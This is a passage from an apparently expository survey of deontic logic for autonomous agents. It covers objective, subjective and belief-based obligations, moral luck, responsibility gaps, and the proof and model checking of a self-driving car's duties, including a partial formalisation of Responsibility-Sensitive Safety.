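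In case 2, the rule has the opposite fault. Refraining is certain to bring €10, which is also the most that a bet can bring, so she clearly ought to refrain. Under the rule, she has that duty if the coin shows tails. But if it shows heads, betting and refraining are both optimal, so she has no duty to refrain. Since she can't rule out heads, she never knows that she ought to refrain.

In case 3 she ought to win, because the optimal choice wins whichever way the coin landed, and she knows this. But she doesn't know which choice that is. "Ought" implies "can" here only in the sense that one of the two bets will in fact succeed. The car behind the slow vehicle is in the same position, since it knows that it ought to bring about the best available outcome but doesn't know how.

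### Kinds of action

One diagnosis is that stit choices are tied too closely to particular moments. In the basic model, betting heads at the moment when the coin shows heads is one set of histories, betting heads at the moment when it shows tails is another, and nothing records that the agent would be doing the same thing in both. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) therefore adds action types to the logic. A type is a kind of action, such as opening a window, and a token is one performance of it, such as opening the bedroom window at eight on Monday morning.

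Action types let us define what it means to do something knowingly. An agent knowingly sees to it that A if the type of action it performs would guarantee A at every moment that it cannot distinguish from the present one. There are then two kinds of ability. Someone told to pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down pack can do so in the sense that one of the cards in front of her is the queen. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) calls this causal ability. She lacks epistemic ability, which on the standard analysis requires a type of action that she knows will produce the result.

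In 2019 Horty used types to define an epistemic ought, which concerns what an agent ought to see to knowingly. The definition compares types of action across all the moments that the agent cannot tell apart. In case 1, betting heads is better than refraining if the coin shows heads and worse if it shows tails. The reverse is true of betting tails, so no type beats another and the agent has no duty to gamble. In case 2, refraining is as good as betting if the coin shows heads and better if it shows tails, so the agent ought to refrain. In case 3, neither bet beats the other, so the agent no longer has a duty to win.

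Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles but object to the formal method. Horty's knowledge relation holds between moments, not situations, so an agent that cannot tell two moments apart also cannot tell any history through one from any history through the other. With the ordinary knowledge operator, an agent then never knows which action it is performing, and expressing such knowledge requires another operator. The same action types must also be available at indistinguishable moments, and no finite list of axioms can state this requirement in Horty's language. In 2019 it was still an open problem whether a finite list could do so in a language with names for the types.

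Types are a natural idea for a machine, because its controller already issues the same command, such as "overtake", whatever lies round the bend. The complaint about axioms matters mainly to someone who wants to automate proofs. Duijf and colleagues also show that a standard stit logic with knowledge but no types can simulate the analyses of epistemic ability that rely on types. So Horty and Pacuit's approach is convenient but doesn't seem necessary.

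### Objective and subjective oughts

The alternative that Broersen and Ramírez Abarca propose keeps Horty's original rule and adds a new one beside it. What an agent *objectively* ought to do follows from dominance at the moment where the agent actually is. What it *subjectively* ought to do depends on the following comparison:

1. Take one of the agent's choices. At each moment the agent cannot rule out, collect the histories that it cannot distinguish from those in the choice. These sets, called epistemic clusters, show what the choice might amount to.
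2. One choice is subjectively at least as good as another if its cluster is at least as good at every one of those moments, whatever the other agents do.
3. A choice is subjectively optimal if no available choice is better by this comparison.
4. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that A if every subjectively optimal choice guarantees A at all the moments the agent cannot rule out.

Clusters serve the same purpose as types. Betting heads on one side of the coin and betting heads on the other count as the same because the agent cannot tell them apart as she does them. The verdicts on the bets are therefore the same as Horty's. In case 1 the agent still knows that she objectively ought to gamble, but this is no longer alarming, because it only means that some bet would win.

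Comparing the car's choices at m1 and m2 gives the same verdicts that dominance gave when the driver's choice was still open. The car may overtake or wait, but it must not reverse. This is a strong point in favour of the subjective ought, because if the car can't see the driver in either case, it should make no difference to the car whether she decided a second ago or decides now.

Neither ought implies the other. In case 2, with the coin showing heads, the agent subjectively ought to refrain but has no objective duty to. In case 3, she objectively ought to win but has no subjective duty to. The subjective ought also provides the missing link to ability, because if an agent subjectively ought to see to it that A, she can do so knowingly, and she always knows what her subjective obligations are.

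Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that the theorems are exactly the formulas true throughout a certain class of models. These models have two value functions, one for objective oughts and one for subjective oughts, so the same history could be worth 10 under one and 2 under the other. They admit that they adopted this feature to make the proof work and have no philosophical reason for it. The axioms might therefore miss some connection between the two oughts that holds only when the two functions agree. The part of the logic without the objective ought avoids this problem because it is complete with a single value function.

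### From knowledge to belief

Like dominance, the subjective ought often gives no guidance, because the knowledge relation records which possibilities remain but not how likely they are. Because knowledge must be true, the relation also cannot represent false beliefs, such as the one a vehicle forms when its camera reports an empty lane while a car is coming.

In 2021 Ramírez Abarca and Broersen added probabilities that represent what each agent believes. An agent fully believes something when it gives it probability 1. The expected-value rule, applied with these probabilities, determines what an agent *doxastically* ought to do (from the Greek word for belief). For the car, this restores the 0.7 threshold for overtaking.

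Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the last eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before he was admitted, but his chart records this incorrectly. The anaesthetist gives the drug, and the patient dies.

| The anaesthetist's choice | Stomach is empty | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
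| Withholds it | 0 | 0 |

In the model, she considers an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one. Giving the drug is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and withholding it is worth 0, so she doxastically ought to give it and knows that she ought to. Objectively, she ought to withhold it. Subjectively, she has no duty either way, because each choice is better in one column. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use the difference between these three oughts to explain why one might excuse her.

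They treat conditional probability as basic instead of deriving it from ordinary probability. Suppose a faulty sensor has led a car to give probability 0 to an oncoming vehicle, and one then appears. The usual formula would require dividing by zero, so it doesn't define what the car should now believe, but their version does. They leave for later work the question of how an agent's *obligations* should change when it learns something, and they describe finding axioms for such revised obligations as a complicated open problem.

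Beliefs and subjective duties can also conflict directly. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen change the values to 2 for giving the drug and 1 for withholding it if the patient's stomach is empty, and to 0 for both if it is not. Giving the drug is then never worse than withholding it and sometimes better, so the anaesthetist subjectively ought to give it. Yet they report that some beliefs make it her doxastic duty to withhold it. This is possible only if the probabilities depend on her choice. If she thinks that the patient has eaten with probability 0.9 when she gives the drug and 0.1 when she withholds it, the expected value of giving it is 0.2 and that of withholding it is 0.9. But her choice cannot affect whether he has already eaten, so a modeller can exclude such cases by requiring the probability of facts already settled to be the same for every choice.

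The proof system for the enlarged logic is sound, complete and decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any formula is a theorem. The class of models is again wider than the intended one, now with three value functions. The language can express that an agent fully believes something, but it has no formulas for probabilities such as 0.9 or for values such as 7. A theorem prover can therefore derive that an agent knows its doxastic duties, but it can't take the odds and payoffs as premises and work out what those duties are, so that calculation has to be done in the model.

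### The Miners' Puzzle

A standard test for theories of obligation and uncertainty resembles case 1 with higher stakes. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten survive. If they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

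| The rescuers' choice | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

It seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft.

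Distinguishing the different oughts explains the conflict. The argument is valid for the objective ought, and its conclusion is true in that sense. The rescuers even know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, just as the gambler knows that she objectively ought to gamble. The conclusion does not hold for the subjective ought, but neither does any other recommendation, because no choice is at least as good as another in both columns. Deriving the intuitive duty to block neither shaft requires probabilities. By expected value, the rescuers ought to block neither unless they are more than 90 per cent sure where the miners are.

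In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) reaches the same verdict without using stit logic. His Deontic Action Model Logic builds on dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how announcements and other actions change what agents know. A model contains the worlds an agent considers possible and assigns each a number for its desirability. A second structure contains the available actions and specifies which worlds are compatible with each. Combining the two shows which worlds would remain possible after each action. The action's expected deontic value is the average desirability of those worlds. An agent ought to perform an action "under condition A" if A holds after the action and no available action has a higher expected deontic value.

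Blocking either shaft leaves one world in which ten miners survive and one in which none do, so its average value is 5. Blocking neither has value 9 and is therefore obligatory. The average treats all worlds as equally likely. On that assumption, the car ought to wait, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.7. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities for future work.

Cignarale's logic handles ties badly, because it makes every action that ties for the highest expected value obligatory, whereas stit allows the agent to choose any of them. In the first betting case all three actions are worth 5 on average, so the agent ought to bet heads, ought to bet tails and ought to refrain. Cignarale regards conflicting obligations as a normal feature of deontic logics, but here the obligations conflict only because the actions have equal expected value.

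A similar tie weakens his example of a duty to inform. Alice must choose a drug for a patient. One almost always works but is useless to people with a certain allergy, and the other works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. Alice does not know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug is worth 50 to her and the second 40. Bethany knows that he has it. If she tells Alice, the first drug's value drops to 0 and Alice ought to use the second. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell her, under the condition that Alice then ought to give the second drug knowing about the allergy. But by his definitions, telling and staying silent have the same expected value for Bethany, because comparing her two actions does not involve predicting which drug Alice will choose. Silence fails to meet the condition only because Alice's knowledge is part of it. Without that condition, Bethany would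 have a duty to stay silent as well as a duty to speak.

Cignarale also offers a proof that his axioms are sound and complete, but the axiom for negation appears to be wrong as printed. Under this axiom, an agent ought to do something under the negation of a condition exactly when the action is possible and the agent has no obligation to do it under the condition itself. No obligation holds under a contradictory condition, so the axiom implies that the rescuers ought to block shaft A under a condition that is always true, which contradicts the solution to the puzzle. Requiring the action to have the highest expected value would repair the axiom.

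### Expected and real consequences of a lie

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) also separates what an agent foresees from what happens, but without using averages. It uses two lists of facts, one for what the agent believes and one for what is true. Applying a single set of causal rules to the agent's beliefs gives the expected consequences of a decision, and applying the same rules to the true facts gives the real ones.

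The test case is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says Madrid, which is false. When the soldiers press him again, he says the cemetery, also meaning to deceive them, but Ramon happens to be there and the soldiers kill Ramon. Icard and colleagues call the second answer an erroneous lie, because Pablo believes it is false but it is true.

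In this example, a killing has the value −4 and other harm has the value −3. Pablo believes that if he names the cemetery, the soldiers will find it empty and punish him for lying, which is worth −3. In reality, naming the cemetery leads to a killing, which is worth −4. The only plan he expects to harm nobody is to name Madrid and escape while the soldiers search there, so a consequentialist who judges by expected consequences permits only that plan. A consequentialist who judges by actual consequences permits the Madrid lie but not the cemetery lie. A rule against dishonesty forbids both lies however they turn out, because it depends only on what Pablo believes when he speaks.

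The program that implements this can compare several moral theories on the same facts, and changing the story requires changing only the facts. Here "expected" refers to the one course of events that follows if the agent's beliefs are true, and it doesn't involve probability. Anything missing from the list of beliefs counts as false, so the model cannot represent someone who has no opinion, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. A car with no information about the lane would treat "another car is coming" as false and expect overtaking to be worth 10. If the modeller had written "the lane is empty" instead, the car would treat that as false and expect a collision.

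## Judging the agent after the outcome is known

Two cars come up behind slow vehicles on similar blind bends. Each assigns a probability of 0.9 to the oncoming lane being empty, and each overtakes. The first gets past, and the second hits a car that was already beyond the bend. In the two-moment model, the first car was at m1 and its history is h1, worth 10, while the second was at m2 and its history is h2, worth 0.

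Any rule that uses only the information available to the cars must treat them alike. Overtaking had an expected value of 9 for each car and waiting had 7, so both should have overtaken if the rule is to maximize expected value, but neither should have under the worst-case rule. Yet people would judge two human drivers very differently, and so would a court. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where we praise or blame someone for something that was partly beyond their control.

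Thomas Nagel distinguished luck in character, in circumstances, in the prior causes of our actions, and in results. *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck* (Meder 2018) concentrates on results because stit can represent actions and their consequences but not an agent's character. Most people accept that a difference outside two agents' control cannot make one morally worse than the other, and luck in results conflicts with this principle.

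### Regret without blame

In Horty's example, two drivers meet on a one-lane road, neither swerves, and one of them later lies in hospital thinking about his choice. The orthodox rule implies that he ought to have swerved, but under the dominance rule he had no duty to, so he breached none. As Meder explains Horty's view, the first judgement is made in hindsight and makes sense of the driver's regret, while the second is made from the standpoint of the moment he chose and gives no ground for blaming him.

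This seems right for the second car if overtaking was permitted. It doesn't help when both agents did something wrong, as in Meder's main example, where two neighbours get equally drunk at a party and drive home along the same road. One arrives safely, but a child runs in front of the other, who cannot stop in time and kills the child.

Meder analyses the case by combining stit with input/output logic, which derives obligations from facts and explicit conditional norms instead of from values. The norms are to never kill or hurt anyone, to always drive carefully, and to stay put if one cannot drive carefully. A driver violates an obligation if the norms require A and the facts imply not-A. By Meder's count, the unlucky driver commits two violations, because he cannot drive carefully and he kills or hurts someone, while the lucky driver commits only the first.

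The count reproduces moral luck without explaining it. It also omits the most important violation, that both men drove when they should have stayed put. Nothing in Meder's list of facts states that driving excludes staying, so the logic cannot detect the conflict. The result is worse in a second example, where two assassins pull the trigger but one gun fails, and the only norm is not to kill. The assassin with the faulty gun violates nothing, because the norm covers only outcomes and not failed attempts. Meder suggests adding operators for knowledge and intention.

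Meder used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the unlucky driver's obligations follow from the norms and facts. It also proved statements about the one-lane road, once Meder had specified a particular model. The argument about regret and blame is in ordinary prose and was not checked by computer. Meder says that nobody has yet proved that the translation of the logic into Isabelle is faithful.

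### Causing, preventing, knowing and intending

*A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, a three-page abstract by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), presents a logic that includes both knowledge and intention. It distinguishes causal, informational and motivational responsibility, each with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. Here [a]A means "agent a sees to it that A", K means "a knows that" and I means "a intends that".

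**Causing.** An agent is actively responsible for A if

[a]A.

The second car caused the collision in this sense. At m2 the other car was already coming, so every history in which the second car overtook contained a collision. If the oncoming driver had been choosing at the same moment, overtaking would have left a safe history open, and the second car would not have caused the collision. So whether the car is causally responsible can depend on whether a driver it cannot detect chose a second earlier.

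**Failing to prevent.** The passive form is

A ∧ ¬[a]¬A,

which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen read as "A was the case and the agent refrained from preventing it". The formula is much weaker than this reading. If A is true, then no agent has guaranteed that it is false, so the second half adds nothing. A parked car with its engine off would be passively responsible for every crash in the street. To express that the agent *could* have prevented A, we need

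A ∧ ◇[a]¬A,

where ◇ means "on at least one history through the moment". The second car satisfies this condition, because it could have waited, and the parked car doesn't.

**Knowing.** An agent knowingly causes A if

K[a]A.

The second car knowingly entered the oncoming lane, but it did not knowingly cause the collision, because it could not distinguish m2 from m1, where overtaking was safe. If a sensor had detected the other car, it would have knowingly caused the collision too.

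In this logic, an agent's intentions are sets of situations it is trying to reach, and it intends A if A is true in every situation in at least one of these sets. Any two non-empty sets must overlap, so an agent cannot intend both to overtake and to wait. (The printed definition mistakenly allows the empty set, which would make every agent intend everything.) If the second car's only aim was to pass safely, as on h1, then it intended to enter the oncoming lane but did not intend to collide.

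Ramírez Abarca and Broersen write "intentionally saw to it that A" as I[a]A, but this can be true when A is false. The assassin with the faulty gun intends to see to a death, although nobody dies. For an intentional killing one must add that the agent did see to it:

[a]A ∧ I[a]A.

This supplies what Meder's analysis lacked, since the two assassins now have the same intention and differ only in what they caused.

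### Degrees of praise and blame

Responsibility becomes praise or blame when an obligation is involved. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen first take the case where an agent objectively, subjectively and doxastically ought to see to it that A. The overtaking example fits if a safe pass is worth 6 instead of 10. Waiting is then the best choice whether or not the lane is empty, so on all three counts the car ought to see to it that there is no collision. If it overtakes and hits someone, the degree of blame depends on what it knew and intended:

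| Did it know that it was not ensuring safety? | Did it intend not to ensure safety? | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Lowest |
| No | Yes | Low |
| Yes | No | Middle |
| Yes | Yes | Highest |

Praise has four matching degrees. A car that waits knows that it is preventing a collision, so it receives the middle degree, or the highest if it also intended to prevent one.

The order of the two middle rows is open to dispute. One driver pulls out on a blind bend hoping to ram somebody, without knowing whether anyone is there. Another doesn't want to hurt anyone but sees an oncoming car and pulls out anyway to save time. On this scale the second driver is more to blame, but many people would disagree. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give no argument for the ranking.

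They also hold that the same degrees apply when only one or two of the three obligations are in force, though the combination may raise or lower the praise or blame by an amount they do not specify. This reintroduces moral luck. Under the original values, the objectively optimal choice for the two cars, overtaking at m1 and waiting at m2, guaranteed in each case that there would be no collision. Each car therefore had an objective duty to ensure this, but no subjective or doxastic duty. The first car fulfilled its duty without knowing it and, since it was aiming at a safe pass, earns a low degree of praise. The second earns the lowest degree of blame for the same manoeuvre on the same evidence. Anyone who wants to keep luck out of the verdict must base praise and blame on the subjective or doxastic ought alone.

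### Influence on another agent's choice

The formulas so far have concerned the car, but somebody set its values. Suppose an operator decides before the trip whether to penalise delay, and the car later chooses by expected value, given a 0.6 probability that the road is clear.

| The car's choice | Without a penalty | With a delay penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 7 | 5 |
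| Reverse | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The penalty changes the best choice from waiting to overtaking. But if the car could still either overtake or wait whatever the operator does, the operator has not seen to it that the car overtakes, and could not have guaranteed that it would wait. Under the formulas for causing and for being able to prevent, the operator therefore neither caused the overtaking nor could have prevented it.

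Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor developed a stit account of social influence that covers such cases. Roughly, one agent influences another to do something if the first agent's choice ensures that the second will do it, provided the second then chooses rationally. The influenced agent keeps its other options, which distinguishes influence from force. If expected value is the test of rationality, the operator who imposes the penalty influences the car to overtake.

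The same analysis also applies when a machine influences a human's choice. A navigation system that reports an empty lane may make overtaking the rational choice for a human driver, though she can still check the lane herself and wait. If she overtakes, she has made the choice and the system has influenced it.

Unlike a person, a controller that always picks the highest score cannot ignore a bonus or a warning. If the modeller holds such a controller fixed, the operator who imposes the penalty sees to it that the car overtakes, and could have ensured that it waited. So the more reliably a machine follows its values, the stronger the case for tracing its choices back to whoever set those values.

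### When nobody could have prevented it

Sometimes no agent could have prevented the harm alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. On their strict interpretation, an agent is counterfactually responsible for violating a norm if the violation occurs and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did. A responsibility gap is the set of action combinations that violate the norm and leave no agent responsible in this sense.

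Their main example is a river with fish in it. It takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish, and factories A and B have 20 kg each. If they decide simultaneously, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump its load. Every combination that kills the fish therefore falls into the gap. If A decides first and B knows what A did, the gap shrinks:

| A | B | Responsible if simultaneous | Responsible if A goes first |
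|---|---|---|---|
| Does not dump | Dumps | Nobody | B |
| Dumps | Does not dump | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumps | Dumps | Nobody | Nobody |

Jiang and Naumov compare this with "give way" signs and priority rules, which determine the order in which drivers decide and therefore who is responsible for an accident.

The second row looks wrong, since A alone killed the fish. A is not counterfactually responsible because, when A decided, B might still have dumped. But A is responsible by the stit formula for causing, because its choice guaranteed that the fish would die. At least part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of definition.

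Jiang and Naumov fill this gap in another way. By not dumping, A would have ensured that B would be responsible if the fish died. They call A *second-order* responsible, which means responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a third factory joins in and all three decide in turn, the first may be only third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act once each in a fixed order, and the norm can be satisfied at all, then every violation leaves someone responsible at some order no higher than n. Shi had earlier proved a bound of 2ⁿ − 1 for a wider class of games. For ten agents, that bound is 1,023, compared with 10 in Jiang and Naumov's result.

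The proof works backwards from a combination of actions that satisfies the norm. If everyone else has done their part in it, the last agent can satisfy the norm by doing hers, and is responsible if she causes a violation. The agent before her can therefore ensure that nobody violates the norm or somebody is responsible. If he fails and nobody is responsible at first order, he is responsible at second order. Repeating this step for each earlier agent leads back to the first agent, at order n.

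Ordering the decisions does not always close the first-order gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a prisoner on death row who escapes execution only if a clemency board and the state governor both support him. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later proves him innocent. Each of them guaranteed the execution, but neither could have prevented it alone. This remains true if the board decides first, because the board cannot bind the governor and the governor cannot overrule the board's refusal. By the definition in Jiang and Naumov's other paper, though, the board is second-order responsible, since its support would have left the governor responsible.

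The reverse happens in the overtaking example with simultaneous choices. On h2 neither the car nor the oncoming driver guaranteed the collision, but either could have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it undesirable too, because each party can blame the other. If diffusion is present when the agents choose simultaneously, no ordering of their choices removes it, because an action that prevents the harm whatever others do still works when they take turns.

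Jiang and Naumov's theorem about higher orders of responsibility assumes that each agent knows all earlier choices, but two cars approaching a blind bend lack this information. Checking for responsibility gaps is also hard when there are many agents. The check must establish whether, for every combination of actions that violates the norm, some agent had an action that would have prevented the violation whatever the others did later. Each further order of responsibility adds two more alternations between "every" and "some". Jiang and Naumov conclude that no efficient general procedure exists, although cases with two factories or two cars are small enough to check in a table.

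### Does "responsible" mean "blameworthy"?

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define responsibility as the relation between an agent and some circumstances by which the agent can be blamed or praised, relative to a system of norms. Their formulas apply to people and machines alike, so a car that satisfies the formulas is blameworthy relative to those norms.

Meder restricts moral responsibility to agents who can tell right from wrong and choose accordingly, and treats involvement in the events that led to a harm as merely causal. Jiang and Naumov apply their definition to artificial agents but suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility should probably pass to owners and manufacturers. Denying machines moral agency is widely thought to create a responsibility gap of its own. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard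 Menges consider whether blaming machines would achieve anything.

One of Jiang and Naumov's examples suggests that counterfactual responsibility is not enough for blame, even among people. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car and broke his neck. In their model, the lorry driver could not have avoided the collision, but the uncle could have avoided it by driving on. The uncle is therefore the only person counterfactually responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. A model that began earlier, when the lorry driver could still have kept his distance, would make the lorry driver responsible too.

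If the definition fails to establish blame for a man who understood traffic law, it cannot do so for a car that applies a table of values. The formulas are more useful for finding what to correct. Investigators should examine the car's values and whoever set them if it knowingly caused a collision, but start with its sensors if it caused one unknowingly.

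## Checking obligations by proof and by model checking

Engineers can use proof or model checking to look for faults in a car's values before a collision. A proof shows that an obligation follows from stated principles and facts. For example, if the car ought to endanger nobody, and it will endanger somebody unless it waits, then it ought to wait in every model where both premises hold. Model checking tests whether an obligation holds in one particular model, such as a diagram of the car's controller with a number for each step.

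Proving an obligation requires some obligations as premises but no values. A model checker computes obligations from the values, and its result holds only for the given model.

### Mechanised proofs in 2005

Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello took the first step towards automating proofs in Horty's logic. In 2005 they used Athena, a computer system for writing and checking proofs, to encode rules for step-by-step reasoning about obligations. If someone wrote a proof that a robot had a certain duty, Athena could check it.

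Lyon and van Berkel describe three gaps in this work. It did not specify a proof search that was certain to stop, construct explicit proofs automatically, or provide an explanation when a search failed. Murakami's decidability proof, a year earlier, used the fact that any formula that can fail fails in some finite model, but it did not guarantee that a program would give a reason anyone can inspect.

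### A proof or a counter-model

Lyon and van Berkel's 2024 procedure always gives such a reason. It uses the models that have ideal worlds instead of values, and these models give the same theorems as Horty's. Given a formula, the procedure tries to describe a world where the formula is false. Some of its rules break the formula into parts and add worlds where needed. Others make the description meet the conditions on ideal worlds and on the independence of agents.

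If every attempt to make the formula false ends in a contradiction, the formula cannot be false, and the record of the steps is a proof. If an attempt reaches no contradiction and no more rules apply, the resulting description is a counter-model.

Suppose that the car is behind the slow vehicle on a blind bend, and that an engineer has written down two premises. The car ought to endanger nobody, and it is settled that if the car waits, it endangers nobody. To find out whether the car ought to wait, the search proceeds as follows:

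1. Suppose that at some world w both premises are true, but the car has no duty to wait.
2. Then there is an ideal world in which the car does not wait. Add such a world and call it u.
3. By the first premise, the car endangers nobody in u.
4. By the second premise, if the car waits in u, it endangers nobody there. It does not wait in u, so this adds nothing.
5. The second premise also applies to w, where it is true if the car does not wait there either.

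No rule remains to apply and there is no contradiction, so the duty to wait does not follow. World u is a counterexample, because the car might reverse there instead of waiting, which would still satisfy the duty to endanger nobody.

Now suppose that a lorry has pulled up behind the car, so the car endangers nobody *only* if it waits. With this as the second premise, step 4 gives two possibilities. Either the car endangers somebody in u, which contradicts step 3, or it waits in u, which contradicts step 2. Both possibilities fail, so the procedure returns a proof that the car ought to wait.

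A search like this could go on forever, because breaking down one formula may add a world, which brings in more formulas to break down, and so on. Lyon and van Berkel give an example with two agents who have at most two choices each. To prevent endless searches, they compare each new world with the earlier worlds that led to it. If one of those has the same formulas and the same ideal status, the search stops expanding the new world. A formula has only finitely many parts, so a repetition must eventually occur.

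### What the procedure can check

The procedure can find an agent's duties and also check whether a choice complies with them. To check a choice, it tests whether the premises imply a duty *not* to make it. If they do not, the choice complies.

This test is much weaker than the one Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, under which a robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible. Suppose the engineer states that the car ought to endanger nobody and that waiting endangers nobody, but forgets to add that overtaking on a blind bend is dangerous. These premises do not imply a duty not to overtake, so overtaking passes the weaker test. It would fail the stricter test, because the premises do not imply that overtaking is permitted either. The stricter test seems right where a missing premise could lead to deaths.

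A third use is to check whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, Yara has promised to return a borrowed hammer before noon and to collect a parcel, but she cannot do both. In this logic every agent has at least one choice that satisfies all its duties, so the procedure derives a contradiction. A designer would learn that Yara cannot fulfil both duties given the facts, but not which one she should set aside. Any obligation follows from contradictory premises, so the other two checks are useful only if the premises are consistent.

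The procedure terminates for any number of agents, with or without a limit on how many choices each has, but it may take a long time. For stit without obligations, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard showed earlier that deciding formulas about a single agent is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for all such formulas. With several agents the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so on the hardest formulas the running time of any algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. Adding obligations cannot make the problem easier, since formulas without them remain a special case.

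Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may not suit decisions that a machine must make quickly. They leave it to future work to write a theorem prover based on the procedure and evaluate it. They also think the proofs and counter-models will help experts, rather than laypeople, understand a machine's duties.

### From an automaton to an obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, developed what they describe as the first model checker for Horty's dominance logic. Its input is a *stit automaton*, a non-deterministic automaton like the one from which they generated their tree, in which each transition from one state to another has a weight. The weight is a number that indicates how good that step is. (These states are situations such as "merging" or "cruising", not the combinations of other agents' choices that the dominance rule calls states.)

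A run is an infinite sequence of transitions, and each run becomes one history. A choice at the start is the set of all runs that begin with the same action. The designer also specifies how to turn the weights along a run into the value of the history, for example by taking a discounted sum, in which later steps count for less, the long-run average, or the lowest weight. If each weight is the time remaining before a collision, then under the last option the value of a history is the shortest time to collision at any point in it.

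In the overtaking example, the car starts in a state behind the slow vehicle. Overtaking has one transition to the open road, with weight 10, and one to a collision, with weight 0. Waiting has two transitions with weight 7, and reversing has one with weight 5 and one with weight 3. If all later weights are 0, the discounted sum gives the six histories their usual values.

The algorithm tests whether the car ought to see to it that A in four steps:

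1. For each available action, build a version of the automaton in which every run starts with that action.
2. Find the highest and lowest values of its runs.
3. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
4. For each action that remains, use an ordinary model checker to test whether A is true on every run that starts with it. The car has the obligation if all these tests succeed.

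The values range from 0 to 10 for overtaking and from 3 to 5 for reversing, and the value for waiting is always 7. Reversing is ruled out because its highest value, 5, is less than the value of waiting. The car does not reverse on any of the remaining runs, so it ought to see to it that it does not reverse. It has no duty to wait, because it does not wait on the runs that start with overtaking. Dominance gave the same verdicts.

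Step 3 and dominance can give different results, because step 3 compares whole ranges of values, whereas dominance compares choices separately for each thing the other driver might do. On the narrow road, waiting is worth 7 or 4 and reversing is worth 5 or 3. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps reversing as an option, although waiting is better whatever the other driver does. This is correct if the automaton describes a single agent and treats the other driver as part of an unpredictable environment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that several agents can be modelled by combining their automata, but the algorithm as printed would still compare only whole ranges.

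The algorithm also mishandles ties. If a safe pass were worth 7 instead of 10, waiting would dominate overtaking, since it would be equally good on a clear road and better otherwise. The algorithm would not rule out overtaking, because 7 is not below 7. Both errors make the algorithm keep too many actions, so it may miss obligations, but it will not report false ones of this simple kind.

### Cost and changes over time

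The computation needed for the check grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton, but exponentially with the length of the formula. The method therefore suits large systems with short requirements. Conditional obligations take more computation, because the program has to follow runs until it is clear whether the condition holds, and the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithms in Python, using the existing model checker nuXmv for the last step. They published the code but reported no running times.

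For discounted sums and long-run averages, they argue that the obligations in each state of the automaton do not depend on how long the system took to get there, so one check per state is enough. Checking only the initial state is not enough, because obligations may change in ways that are easy to get wrong.

An agent can lose a duty by making a wrong choice. Suppose the car ought to see to it that it is in its own lane at the next moment. If it pulls out instead, it can't be in its own lane when that moment comes, so it no longer has the duty. Even a duty to do something *eventually* can disappear after a wrong choice, although the agent could still fulfil it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that a duty about the next moment still holds at that moment if the agent makes an optimal choice now. A duty to do something eventually also holds at the next moment if, in addition, the agent could not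 have fulfilled it immediately.

### Formalising Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposal by Mobileye, a division of Intel, for how self-driving cars should behave. It aims to prevent all accidents if every car follows it, without making cars so cautious that they hold up traffic. The proposal uses equations of motion, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave these out and encode the rules as obligations and permissions. They omit two of the six rules as too vague:

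| Rule | Encoding |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit someone from behind | A duty to see to it that there is no such collision, or a weaker duty not to see to one |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | A duty to see to it that no cut-in is ever reckless |
| 3. Take the right of way only when others give it | A duty for each car not to proceed without it, and a duty for all cars together to give it to someone |
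| 4. Be careful where visibility is limited | None |
| 5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | None |
| 6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | A permission not to hold back until others give way |

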